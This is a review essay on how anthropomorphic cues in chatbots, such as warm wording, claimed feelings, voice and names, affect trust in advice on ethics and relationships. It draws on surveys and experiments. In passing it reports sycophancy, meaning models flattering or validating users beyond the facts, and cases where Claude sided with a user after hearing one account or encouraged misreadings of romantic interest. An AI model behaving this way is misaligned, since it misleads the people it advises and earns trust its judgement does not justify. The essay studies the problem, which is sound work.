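# How human-like cues in chatbots affect trust in their advice on ethics and relationships

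## Background: personal advice from chatbots, human-like cues and trust

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. People mostly use them for work and for looking things up, but a sizeable minority also ask about their private lives, such as whether they treated someone badly or how to talk to a partner who has gone quiet. The replies tend to be friendly and are sometimes affectionate. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have been studying whether that tone makes people trust the advice, and whether the advice is good enough to justify that trust.

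Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to skip a close friend's wedding because the flights cost too much, and to tell her only a week before. The chatbot could reply, "Missing the wedding was acceptable given the cost. Giving one week's notice was not, and an apology is appropriate." Or it could reply, "Oh, that sounds like a horrible spot to be in, torn between your savings and someone you love. It makes me sad just reading it. I don't think you were wrong to miss the wedding, but I do feel a week's notice was unfair to her, and I'd apologise." Both replies give the same verdict and differ only in tone.

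The warm reply is full of anthropomorphic cues, which are features of a chatbot's wording, voice or appearance that resemble human traits. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists first-person pronouns, phrases like "I understand", emojis, names, voices and avatars as examples. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to the system. Two people can read the same sympathetic sentence and form different ideas of what produced it. In written comments included in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, one user calls AI "my best friend", while another writes that AI doesn't care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does". If researchers add cues and trust goes up, they have learned about the effect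 of the cues, but they still have to measure anthropomorphism separately before they can say it was the reason.

Tone and content are also separate, although they often vary together in practice. A chatbot could keep the warmth of the second wedding reply but drop the criticism, telling the user that they did nothing wrong and that a real friend would understand. If users trusted that reply more, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was the kind wording or being cleared of blame. A model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant is usually called sycophancy. Experiments that only compare warm, supportive replies with cold, critical ones can't separate its effect from that of tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied tone and content independently in one experiment.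 Their 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in wording that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

### How many people ask

The estimates depend a lot on the wording of the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*), and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so that is roughly one in five users. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the same survey by age. The share using chatbots for "emotional support or advice" is 20% among adults under 30, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 2% among those 65 and over.

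The headline figure from the Elon University survey of May 2026 is much higher, with 27% of US adults who use the internet counted as "AI companion users". But that label covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. In the survey's detailed tables, 38% of this group had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices (Rainie and Husser, 2026). That works out to about 10% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's figure, although the questions differ.

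Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. This is much higher than Pew's 20% for the same age group, and the difference is hard to explain unless it comes from the wording. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to word a text to an ex has sought relationship advice, but may not think of that as emotional support. It seems safest to treat half as a guess at how many young adults have ever tried it, and a fifth as a guess at how many see it as one of the things they use chatbots for.

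In a British poll of 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of adults in Generation Z, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026). In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) put a similar question only to people who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, or about a fifth of the whole sample of 2,002. The two results may be close partly by luck, because Enock and Margetts recruited online and their sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. In their sample, 93% had used a chatbot before, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite.

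Usage logs count conversations instead of people. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 12% relationships, so relationship guidance made up somewhat under 1% of all the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users are not typical of the public.

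Good figures on moral advice are harder to find. Anthropic had a separate category for ethics, but it was one of five that together made up the remaining quarter of guidance conversations. In Enock and Margetts's survey, a quarter of weekly users had "deep and meaningful conversations" with chatbots at least occasionally, but the survey's examples included politics and music as well as religion and morality. These numbers probably understate how often people seek moral advice, since many moral questions come up inside questions about relationships. The wedding question is both moral and about a relationship, as is one from an Elon respondent who described the problem to "him", apparently the chatbot, and then asked "how to fix it and what did I do wrong".

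Of the six topics in Enock and Margetts's survey, respondents reported the least trust in chatbots on personal relationships. About 38% trusted them at least somewhat on this topic, against 67% on health. For relationship advice, 90% trusted friends and family, 78% experts and 48% online search. People who ask chatbots for advice are more positive about it. In the Social Market Foundation poll, 54% of those who used AI for personal advice found it more helpful than their family and friends. These findings are compatible, since people who expect bad advice mostly don't ask for it. In Enock and Margetts's survey, regular users had roughly 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots that other respondents had, depending on the topic, but a single survey can't show whether use increases trust or the reverse.

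### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran a series of experiments on the idea that "computers are social actors". In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different computer did, much as people are more polite about a colleague's work to that colleague's face. Hardly any of them believed that computers have feelings. Ferrario and colleagues summarise the later work in this tradition similarly, saying that people routinely apply social norms to machines they know aren't human.

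Most users seem to know they are talking to a program, which is often offered as reassurance. When Enock and Margetts asked weekly users how human-like their interactions felt, 45% chose "slightly", 36% "moderately" and only 5% "completely". If Nass was right, though, someone who answers "slightly" can still react to a chatbot's sympathetic sentence roughly as they would to a person's sympathy.

In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory of why some people anthropomorphise more than others. It has three factors. The first is knowledge. People know far more about human minds than about anything else that behaves in complicated ways, so they draw on that knowledge by default, and do so more readily when the thing is more human-like. The other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict what is in front of them, a motive Epley and his colleagues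 call effectance, and treating a puzzling system as a person with intentions is a quick way to make sense of it. People also want company, and those who lack it are more inclined to find a companion in something non-human.

For the wedding question, the theory predicts that the warm reply will bring knowledge about humans to mind more easily than the neutral one, especially if the user is lonely. The Elon tables offer weak evidence for the prediction about loneliness. Among the least sociable respondents, 20% described AI as having become somewhat like a friend or confidante, compared with 14% of the most sociable. That is a small gap for a survey of 1,000 people, and friendship is only a rough stand-in for anthropomorphism.

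Once a user treats the chatbot socially, they form an impression of it. Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick have argued that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone seems friendly and well-meaning) and competence (whether they seem capable). The usual explanation is that when meeting a stranger, it helps to know what they intend towards you and whether they can carry it out. The warm wedding reply should score higher on warmth. Its effect on perceived competence could go either way, since a reader might take the gushing as a sign that the adviser isn't serious, or as skill with people, which is a large part of competence at this kind of advice.

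Empathy can make a reply come across as warm, and it comes in two kinds. In a chatbot, cognitive empathy is wording that shows an understanding of what the other person thinks and feels, like "torn between your savings and someone you love". Affective empathy in humans means sharing the feeling; in a chatbot it means wording that expresses shared feeling, like "it makes me sad just reading it". Users may not distinguish between the two. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. They wrote separate questions for cognitive empathy, affective empathy and anthropomorphism, but the answers were so closely correlated that they had to merge all three into one measure, "Humanlikeness". Asking users which kind of empathy made them trust a chatbot is therefore unlikely to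 work well, so researchers who want to know have to vary the chatbot's wording themselves.

### Trust and reliance

Amat-Lefort and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. The definition comes from organisational research, where Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published an influential version in 1995. They also proposed that people decide whether to trust another party based on its ability, benevolence and integrity. In the wedding case, where a friendship is at stake, the user might take the advice because they think the chatbot is good at judging such things (ability), because it seems to want what is best for them (benevolence), or because they expect it to be honest and stick to decent principles even when the truth is unwelcome (integrity).

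Ability is close to competence, and benevolence is close to warmth. Integrity has no obvious counterpart in Fiske's pair, and it may matter most here, since a warm person can still be untrustworthy. When people worry about a caring chatbot whose advice favours its maker over the user, they have in mind roughly an adviser that sounds benevolent but lacks integrity.

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, originally for research on robots, to measure these parts separately. Respondents rate how well each word on a list fits the machine, from 0 to 7, or answer that the word does not fit this kind of machine at all. The revised version groups the words into five dimensions. Two of these, "reliable" and "competent", make up performance trust, the belief that an adviser is capable and dependable. The other three, "ethical", "transparent" and "benevolent",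 make up moral trust, the belief that it is honest, well-meaning and principled. The Elon survey used a single question instead, and 46% of companion users said they had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in the information and advice they got from AI. This figure does not separate performance trust from moral trust.

The scale's words for "benevolent" include "kind" and "considerate", which are near-synonyms for warmth. A reply in a kind tone could therefore raise moral trust almost by definition, even if the user doesn't think the chatbot is any more honest, so the scores on "ethical" and "transparent" are more informative in studies of warm chatbots.

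All of this concerns stated trust. Reliance means acting on advice, or changing a judgement because of it, and people may rely on chatbots more or less than their stated trust suggests. A user who calls chatbots untrustworthy may still send an apology that one drafted. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and general use. Among more educated and better-off people, use of chatbots for emotional support depended on trust, while older and less well-off people used them for practical reasons, such as round-the-clock availability, whether or not they trusted them. But using a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean following its advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, came closer to measuring reliance. They had UK adults talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships, and asked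 them two to three weeks later whether they had followed the advice. These self-reports still depend on people remembering what the advice was and why they acted as they did.

Researchers generally want users' trust to be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the quality of the advice, so more trust isn't good or bad in itself. The term comes from work on pilots and other operators of automated systems. The two wedding replies can test for calibration because they give the same verdict and recommendation. A user who trusts the warm reply more is responding to something other than the quality of the judgement. Delivery does seem to be part of the quality of personal advice, since a person who feels attacked may not listen. That is a reason to find the warm reply more useful, but not to think its verdict is more likely to be correct.

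### Why the advice is hard to check

Calibration requires a way to find out how good the advice was. This is easy with driving directions, because the driver can see whether they led to the destination. In the wedding example there may be no agreed answer to compare against, since sensible people disagree about how much money one should spend to attend a friend's wedding. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that a chatbot's affirmation of its user is harder to verify than its agreement with a factual claim. Their example is the reply "You did what's right for you" to a user who fears having done wrong. For part of their work they used the votes on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers decide who was in the wrong. These votes give researchers a benchmark, although the majority can be mistaken, and the voters, like the chatbot, are judging from what one person chose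 to write.

The chatbot has only the user's account, and people leave things out, often without meaning to. For example, a user complaining about a friend might not mention that the friend had offered to pay for a flight. Anthropic found conversations in which Claude agreed outright that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's side, and others in which it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Such mistakes are hard for users to notice because their own accounts led to them.

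The results also come late, if at all. The friend may accept the apology and then drift away over the following year, and the user will never learn whether a phone call would have gone better than a message. The gap of two or three weeks in the study by Luettgau and colleagues is long enough to find out whether somebody followed the advice, but rather short for finding out how it affected a friendship. So the user ends up judging the adviser instead of the advice, and with a chatbot there is little to judge apart from how it writes.

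The obvious remedy is to ask somebody else. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The true share is presumably higher, since some people may have done so without telling the chatbot.

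## Which features make a chatbot seem human, and whether that makes people trust it

A user who can't check a chatbot's advice has to judge it by how the chatbot comes across. Designers have a lot of control over this, since they can give the chatbot a name, a voice, a chatty style or a habit of asking follow-up questions. Experiments that vary these features mostly find that some of them make a chatbot seem more human, though often by less than one might expect. The effect on trust is much less certain, and two of the largest experiments found no overall increase in trust.

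### Kinds of cue

The cues fall roughly into five kinds. For the wedding question, they might look like this:

- Wording: the chatbot writes "I think you owe her an apology" instead of "An apology is appropriate", or adds an emoji.
- Claims to feelings or a life history: "It makes me sad just reading it", or "I once missed my cousin's wedding and still regret it".
- Conversational behaviour: it asks how long the two have been friends, refers back to the answer later, or pauses as if typing.
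- Voice: it reads the reply aloud.
- Name and face: it goes by "Alex" and has a portrait photo.

These kinds of cue overlap, since "I'm sorry to hear that" is both a polite phrase and, read literally, a claim to a feeling. Claims to a life history stand out because they are plainly false when a program makes them, and there is little evidence on their effects. In *You Go First* (2023), a small experiment with 86 people, a hidden human played the chatbot. Participants trusted it more and found it more empathetic when it answered their disclosures with its own, but they didn't feel more friendship towards it.

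Among the other cues, writing style seems to matter more than a name or a picture. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, nearly all of them American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was named "David" or "bot#156", had a man's photo or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a friendly style with small talk or a distant, procedural one. On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, the friendly style added 0.29 points, the man's photo added 0.20, which was of borderline statistical significance, and the name "David" added 0.01.

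Adding more cues doesn't always help either. In the same experiment, a chatbot with a human name and photo but machine-like writing seemed no more human than one with no human-like features. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that nonverbal cues on their own made a chatbot seem less human. People may also notice when cues don't fit together. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, users were more willing to share personal information with a chatbot whose appearance and conversational style matched, although willingness to share isn't quite the same as trust.

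### What users notice

Researchers chose all of those features themselves. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) started by asking users what had seemed human to them. They ran two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted live, in their own language, with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whereas much of the earlier research relied on written scenarios or single replies.

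Study 1 had 1,100 participants, 200 of them in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. They talked with a chatbot for four to five minutes about everyday things like food and cooking. Afterwards, almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 25% as machine-like. On questions about specific traits, 78% rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

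Participants also explained in their own words what made them feel they were or weren't talking to a human. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), followed by how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%), how fast it responded (22.5%) and whether it seemed authentic (18.4%). Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul.

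Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphise chatbots because of how the chatbots write and build rapport, not because people think they are conscious or moral beings. The answers could also be read differently, because people who have to explain an impression tend to point to things they could observe. Someone might say that a stranger on the phone sounded friendly because she laughed at the right moments, but nobody would add that she was conscious. The 75% who ticked "conscious" may have meant it, although the researchers suspect that the question suggested the idea to them.

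The percentages are also rough. They count mentions in either direction, so a complaint that replies came too fast to be human counts the same as praise for their speed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into topics. Its labels matched those of the human coders only moderately well, partly because the coders often disagreed with each other. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

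Ratings of human-likeness differed a lot between countries. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers chose this grouping after looking at the scores, so the comparison describes the sample and doesn't test a theory about culture.

### A more human-like chatbot and a trust game

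Study 2 varied the chatbot's human-like cues and had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It grouped the cues into two bundles. One, "design characteristics", gave the chatbot a name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, an informal tone, and replies that varied in length and speed. The other, "conversational sociability", made it warm and empathetic, had it ask social follow-up questions, and adapted its personality to the user's style. Each participant talked to one of four versions, with each bundle set either high or low. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

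People rated the chatbot 0.386 points more human-like on the five-point scale when both bundles of cues were high than when both were low. The difference is clear but not large, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. All four versions ran on GPT-4o, which is fairly sociable even when told to be factual, so the versions probably differed less than their descriptions suggest. People also sent more messages to the most human-like version, perhaps partly because it wrote longer replies.

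Across the whole sample, the human-like versions did not significantly increase stated trust. The questionnaire asked how much people trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans.

People can say they trust a chatbot without risking anything, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also used a trust game, a standard experiment in economics. The participant starts with 100 points, which are worth real money, and decides how many to send to the chatbot. The chatbot receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. If a participant sends 60 points, the chatbot receives 180. If it returns half, the participant ends up with 130 points, the 40 they kept plus 90. If it returns nothing, they have only the 40. Participants gain from sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives,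 so the researchers used the amount sent as a measure of trust.

People trusted the most and least human-like chatbots almost equally, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations between the versions.

However, the game comes closer to testing whether people expect a chatbot to treat them fairly than whether they would take its advice about a friend. Participants were told that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, so they could reasonably hold points back from it while still believing what it told them about something else.

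The overall result doesn't show some differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design was associated with higher stated trust, more interest in using the chatbot again and a stronger belief that it would make a good friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the human-like design characteristics without the sociability. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when something seems unnatural because they are more familiar with human-like machines. But they also say that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects could lead one to expect the opposite, so culture could have explained either result.

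Each version had only about 100 people in each country, too few to detect small or moderate effects. Six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons with the plainest chatbot make 108 estimates, and about five would look significant by chance. The Brazilian and Japanese results are worth following up, but they are weak grounds for designing chatbots differently for each country.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues deliberately kept the conversations to harmless topics, partly for ethical reasons, which limits what we can conclude about personal advice. Someone who has just described a falling-out with a friend has more at stake than someone chatting about recipes, and more reason to wonder whether the chatbot is on their side. Sympathy could make them trust it more or make them wary. The researchers themselves warn that the results may not carry over to medical or financial advice, or to emotional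 support in a crisis. They did the research at Google, which sells chatbots, and they use it to argue against blanket restrictions on human-like design. The data support that argument reasonably well for small talk.

### Voice and the word "I"

Both of these experiments used text. An earlier study, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024), looked at voice. Its 2,165 American participants asked a simulated chatbot twenty fixed questions about medications, health, careers, travel and cooking, and got prewritten answers. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

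The voice made the system seem more human, and people rated its answers as slightly more accurate, although the words were the same. It didn't change how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they would check the answers elsewhere. Participants listened but didn't speak, so a spoken conversation might have a larger effect.

Using "I" didn't make the system seem more human. It slightly raised the perceived accuracy of answers about medications and slightly lowered that of answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" sounded like an expert speaking in the medication answers and like a personal opinion in the career answers. If they are right, "I think you were unfair to her" might carry less authority than "You were unfair to her." But the shifts were tiny, and people may have stopped reading an opening line they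 saw twenty times.

### Why seeming human may not be enough

In these experiments, people who found the chatbot more human tended to trust it more. In the investment study, perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with trust in the adviser's competence and at 0.59 with trust based on its apparent care and goodwill. Yet none of the cues had a significant effect on either kind of trust. Reani and colleagues think the cues affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot seems. The correlations could also arise because some people like chatbots and rate them highly on everything, or because trusting a chatbot makes it seem more human.

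Cohn and colleagues found a similar link between anthropomorphism and trustworthiness. One of the five items in their anthropomorphism score was how competent the system seemed, so the two measures partly overlapped.

The investment study found no effect on trust, but it could easily have missed one. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation between human-likeness and goodwill-based trust were causal, that trust would have risen by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a study of this size would miss an effect that small about half the time. This explanation is less convincing for the trust game, where the cues had nearly twice the effect on human-likeness.

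There is also no general reason to trust an adviser more because it seems human. People distrust many humans, and a chatty financial adviser can seem friendly but unprofessional. Among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about investing, those who found the chatbot more human also saw its recommendation as riskier. Among those who knew little about investing, the researchers found no clear link after accounting for trust. Many people would probably call themselves knowledgeable about their own friendships, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same pattern holds for advice about friendship.

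Another possibility is that the cues affect only part of trust. In *Tricking into Trusting?*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) tested how typing behaviour and a personalised form of address affected 617 people's trust in ChatGPT's ability, benevolence and integrity. They report that typing behaviour made ChatGPT seem more benevolent, regardless of how inclined people were to anthropomorphise in general. In *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025) describe another case in which human-like design did not foster trust.

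Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar pattern among 270 Reddit users who saw an AI assistant built into a discussion page. Among users who rated the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person also rated it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or more principled. This is a correlation, because the experiment varied the assistant's functions and explanations, not how human-like it was. In Schimmelpfennig's second study, people likewise rated the sociable chatbot as more human, but no more competent or intelligent, and no more aligned with their own goals.

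The University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots* describes a study suggesting that a chatbot can seem more benevolent without becoming much more trusted. Participants judged a chatbot that used their name and referred to earlier conversations as more benevolent and more competent, but not as having significantly more integrity, and their overall trust was not significantly higher. Benevolence mattered less to them as long as the chatbot seemed competent and honest.

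Some evidence is more encouraging for designers. Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which pooled experiments on text chatbots and found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on average. But it combined trust with outcomes such as rapport, mood and general attitudes, and the effect varied with the type of cue and the task. Human-like cues may therefore not increase trust at all in some settings.

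Benevolence may matter more in personal advice. Someone choosing an investment can get by with an indifferent adviser who is competent and honest, but someone asking whether they wronged a friend may care much more about whether the adviser means well. If so, a cue that only makes a chatbot seem kinder could have more influence on them than it had in these experiments.

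## Warmth, competence and empathy as separate causes of trust

Friendly wording usually changes several things at once, so comparing friendly replies with neutral ones is a poor test of whether warmth increases trust in personal advice. The phrase "torn between your savings and someone you love", for example, sounds kind but also shows an understanding of the problem. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth, competence, cognitive empathy and affective empathy separately. Competence changed trust about four times as much as warmth did. Cognitive empathy raised trust about as much as warmth did, and affective empathy had no detectable effect.

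### Nine versions of one chatbot

Kadambi and colleagues recruited 115 people through a University of Southern California subject pool and in the Los Angeles area. Their average age was just under 21. Each participant talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 about one assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century US history, healthy living or relationship advice. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Google helped fund the research, and some of the researchers work there.

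For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, in nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive and affective empathy in the same way. Participants had two exchanges with each version, 18 in total, and rated each version on seven-point scales. One of the questions was "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

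In the wedding example, a highly competent reply might suggest phoning the friend instead of texting, and apologising separately for the short notice and for missing the day. A very warm reply might open with "I'm really glad you asked about this." The phrase "torn between your savings and someone you love" would count as cognitive empathy, and "it makes me sad just reading it" would count as affective empathy.

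The table shows how many points the average rating rose when each quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness | Usefulness | Closeness to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | no clear effect | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | no clear effect | 0.49 | no clear effect | 0.27 |

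Competence had by far the largest effect on trust in the chatbot but no clear effect on how human it seemed. Affective empathy made it seem more human but did not make people trust it more. This may help explain why experiments that give chatbots names, photos and chatty styles often make them seem more human without changing how much people trust them.

Most of the gains in trust came between the minimal and medium settings. Going from medium to maximal competence added 0.34 points of trust, but the same step made no significant difference for warmth or cognitive empathy. Participants did notice the extra warmth, since they rated the maximal version more than a point warmer than the medium one. If ordinary chatbots are already at least moderately friendly, which seems likely, making them extremely warm may add little trust.

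As far as the study could tell, warmth raised trust by about the same amount at every level of competence, even when the chatbot's answers were bad. Warmth also raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.40 points. These effects are small, but they are a problem for calibrated trust because a friendly tone doesn't make a poor answer any better.

Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, and that the most human-like versions were both warm and competent. Their main analysis doesn't support this very well, because they found no significant effect of competence on human-likeness and no significant sign that the effect of warmth depended on competence.

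All of these effects may be larger than in ordinary use. Participants rated nine versions of the same chatbot in a row, so they could compare them and probably guess what was changing. A person asking about a friend's wedding usually sees one reply and has nothing to compare it with.

### What the competence result means

A chatbot instructed to be incompetent presumably gives worse answers, and participants found its answers three points less useful, so it was sensible to trust it less. The large effect of competence is at least partly good news, because it suggests that people's trust responds to the quality of what they read.

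However, the researchers' instructions described competence as including confidence as well as intelligence and skill, so some of the competent versions may have earned trust by sounding confident. The experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from that of intelligence and skill, and the difference matters a lot for personal advice. A user who reads "You should call her tonight" can't easily tell whether the confidence is justified, whereas a student can often tell when an explanation of cell division makes no sense.

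The single trust question is another limitation, because it doesn't distinguish performance trust from moral trust. People who have been discussing US history probably take it to mean "Do you believe what it tells you?", which favors competence. Warmth might have done better if the question had been whether the chatbot was honest or had their interests at heart. The instructions also complicate the result for warmth. They listed trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm speaker, so the warm versions may have sounded honest as well as friendly.

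### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, users' answers about cognitive and affective empathy were too closely correlated to analyse separately. Kadambi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the chatbot's wording, and found that the two kinds of empathy had different effects on trust. It is less clear that empathy caused the difference.

Going from minimal to maximal instructions for cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of how well the chatbot could take their perspective by only 0.31 points. The instructions for affective empathy raised the same rating by 0.46 points. The cognitive instructions had a larger effect on perceived competence, which rose by 0.80 points. The most natural explanation is that a reply showing an understanding of the question is also a better reply. On this reading, the user trusts "torn between your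 savings and someone you love" because it shows that the chatbot has followed the problem, which makes its advice more likely to be relevant.

The lack of an effect for affective empathy is easy to overinterpret, because only nine of the 57 people in that half of the experiment were getting relationship advice, while 28 were discussing biology or history. A conversation about a topic like photosynthesis involves little feeling to share, so a chatbot that tries to share it may seem odd.

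The study could also have missed a small effect. The affective instructions made the chatbot seem 1.31 points warmer, a little under half the increase from the warmth instructions. If trust had risen with perceived warmth at the same rate as in the other half of the experiment, it would have gone up by a little under 0.3 points, which an experiment with 57 people could easily miss. So the results are decent evidence that expressions of shared feeling don't raise trust much across a mix of topics, but weak evidence about their effect on someone who has just described losing a friend.

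### Whether personal topics make a difference

Kadambi and colleagues write in their abstract that personal topics such as relationship advice "amplified these effects". Their results support this less strongly than the wording suggests. Topic explained little of the variation in people's ratings. Its overall effect was significant for eight of the twenty outcomes, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

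The researchers then grouped relationship advice and healthy living as personal topics and compared them with two factual topics, biology and history. The chatbot seemed more human on the personal topics, averaging 4.09 against 3.32 in the warmth and competence half of the study and 3.92 against 3.24 in the empathy half. In the warmth and competence half, people also felt closer to it on personal topics. But trust, perceived competence and usefulness did not differ significantly between personal and factual topics in either half.

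"Amplified" would normally mean that warmth or empathy made a bigger difference when people asked about relationships. The combined comparison instead tests whether ratings were higher on personal topics in general, whatever the chatbot's settings. It also provides little evidence about relationships in particular, since only 25 of the 57 people in the personal group had that topic, and the other 32 talked about healthy living.

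*Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, suggests that personal topics may even lower trust slightly. In one experiment, 179 students used ChatGPT, with the older GPT-3.5 model, for four tasks. Two were technical (coding and searching for information), and two were discussions of a mental health problem and a moral question. Students thought ChatGPT more capable of feeling (by 0.30 points) and slightly more capable of thinking and planning in the discussions than in the technical tasks, but they trusted it 0.16 points less.

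This doesn't really conflict with the Los Angeles study's finding that topic made no difference to trust. Each of Hüholt's students did all four tasks, so the study compared each student's own responses across tasks. Kadambi and colleagues had to compare different people, and a difference of 0.16 points would have been far too small for them to detect.

Hüholt varied the task but didn't manipulate ChatGPT's style, so the experiment doesn't show that seeming human lowers trust. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since students who saw more of a mind in ChatGPT on the personal tasks tended to lose less trust in it. The overall drop may reflect doubts about whether a program should be judging moral questions. ChatGPT used much more emotional language on the personal tasks, but this didn't explain why it seemed more capable of feeling. The subject of the conversation may have been enough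 to give that impression.

People may also want a chatbot to have a human manner even if they don't especially trust it. In another of Hüholt's experiments, 113 people compared a plain version of a chatbot with a more human-like one. Of those who saw a mental health chatbot, 63% preferred the more human-like version, while 70% of those who saw a smart-home assistant preferred the plain one.

### Investments, charity and emotional support

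Warmth affected trust in the Los Angeles study, but a friendly style had no significant effect on trust in the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues. The strength of the cues probably explains much of this difference, since the warmth instructions raised perceived human-likeness more than four times as much as the friendly style did. Each investor also saw only one chatbot.

In the investment study, participants who had more trust in the adviser's competence thought its recommendation less risky. Those who had more trust in its goodwill did not, and in one analysis they thought it slightly riskier. A single question about trust would not have shown this difference. These are only correlations, but they suggest that believing an adviser means well is not enough to make its advice feel safe. This makes sense for investments, because a well-meaning adviser can still recommend one that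 loses money.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the UK and the European Union chat for three minutes with "Alex", a fundraising chatbot for a fictional wildlife charity. They varied whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, and authoritative or submissive. They also varied whether it appealed to emotion, with personal stories and expressions of grief or joy, or to reason, with statistics. Participants trusted the emotional and rational versions about equally, but rated the rational one 0.36 points more competent. Pessimism reduced trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37.

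This fits the finding that affective empathy did little for trust, and the participants, whose average age was 45, were much older than the Los Angeles students. But grief about animals is not the same as sharing a user's feelings. The contrast between emotion and reason was also unclear, since in a separate check fewer than half of the people who talked to a pessimistic, rational Alex recognised it as rational. Trust also predicted behaviour poorly. People trusted the pessimistic versions less but gave them slightly more money, although the difference in giving was only borderline significant.

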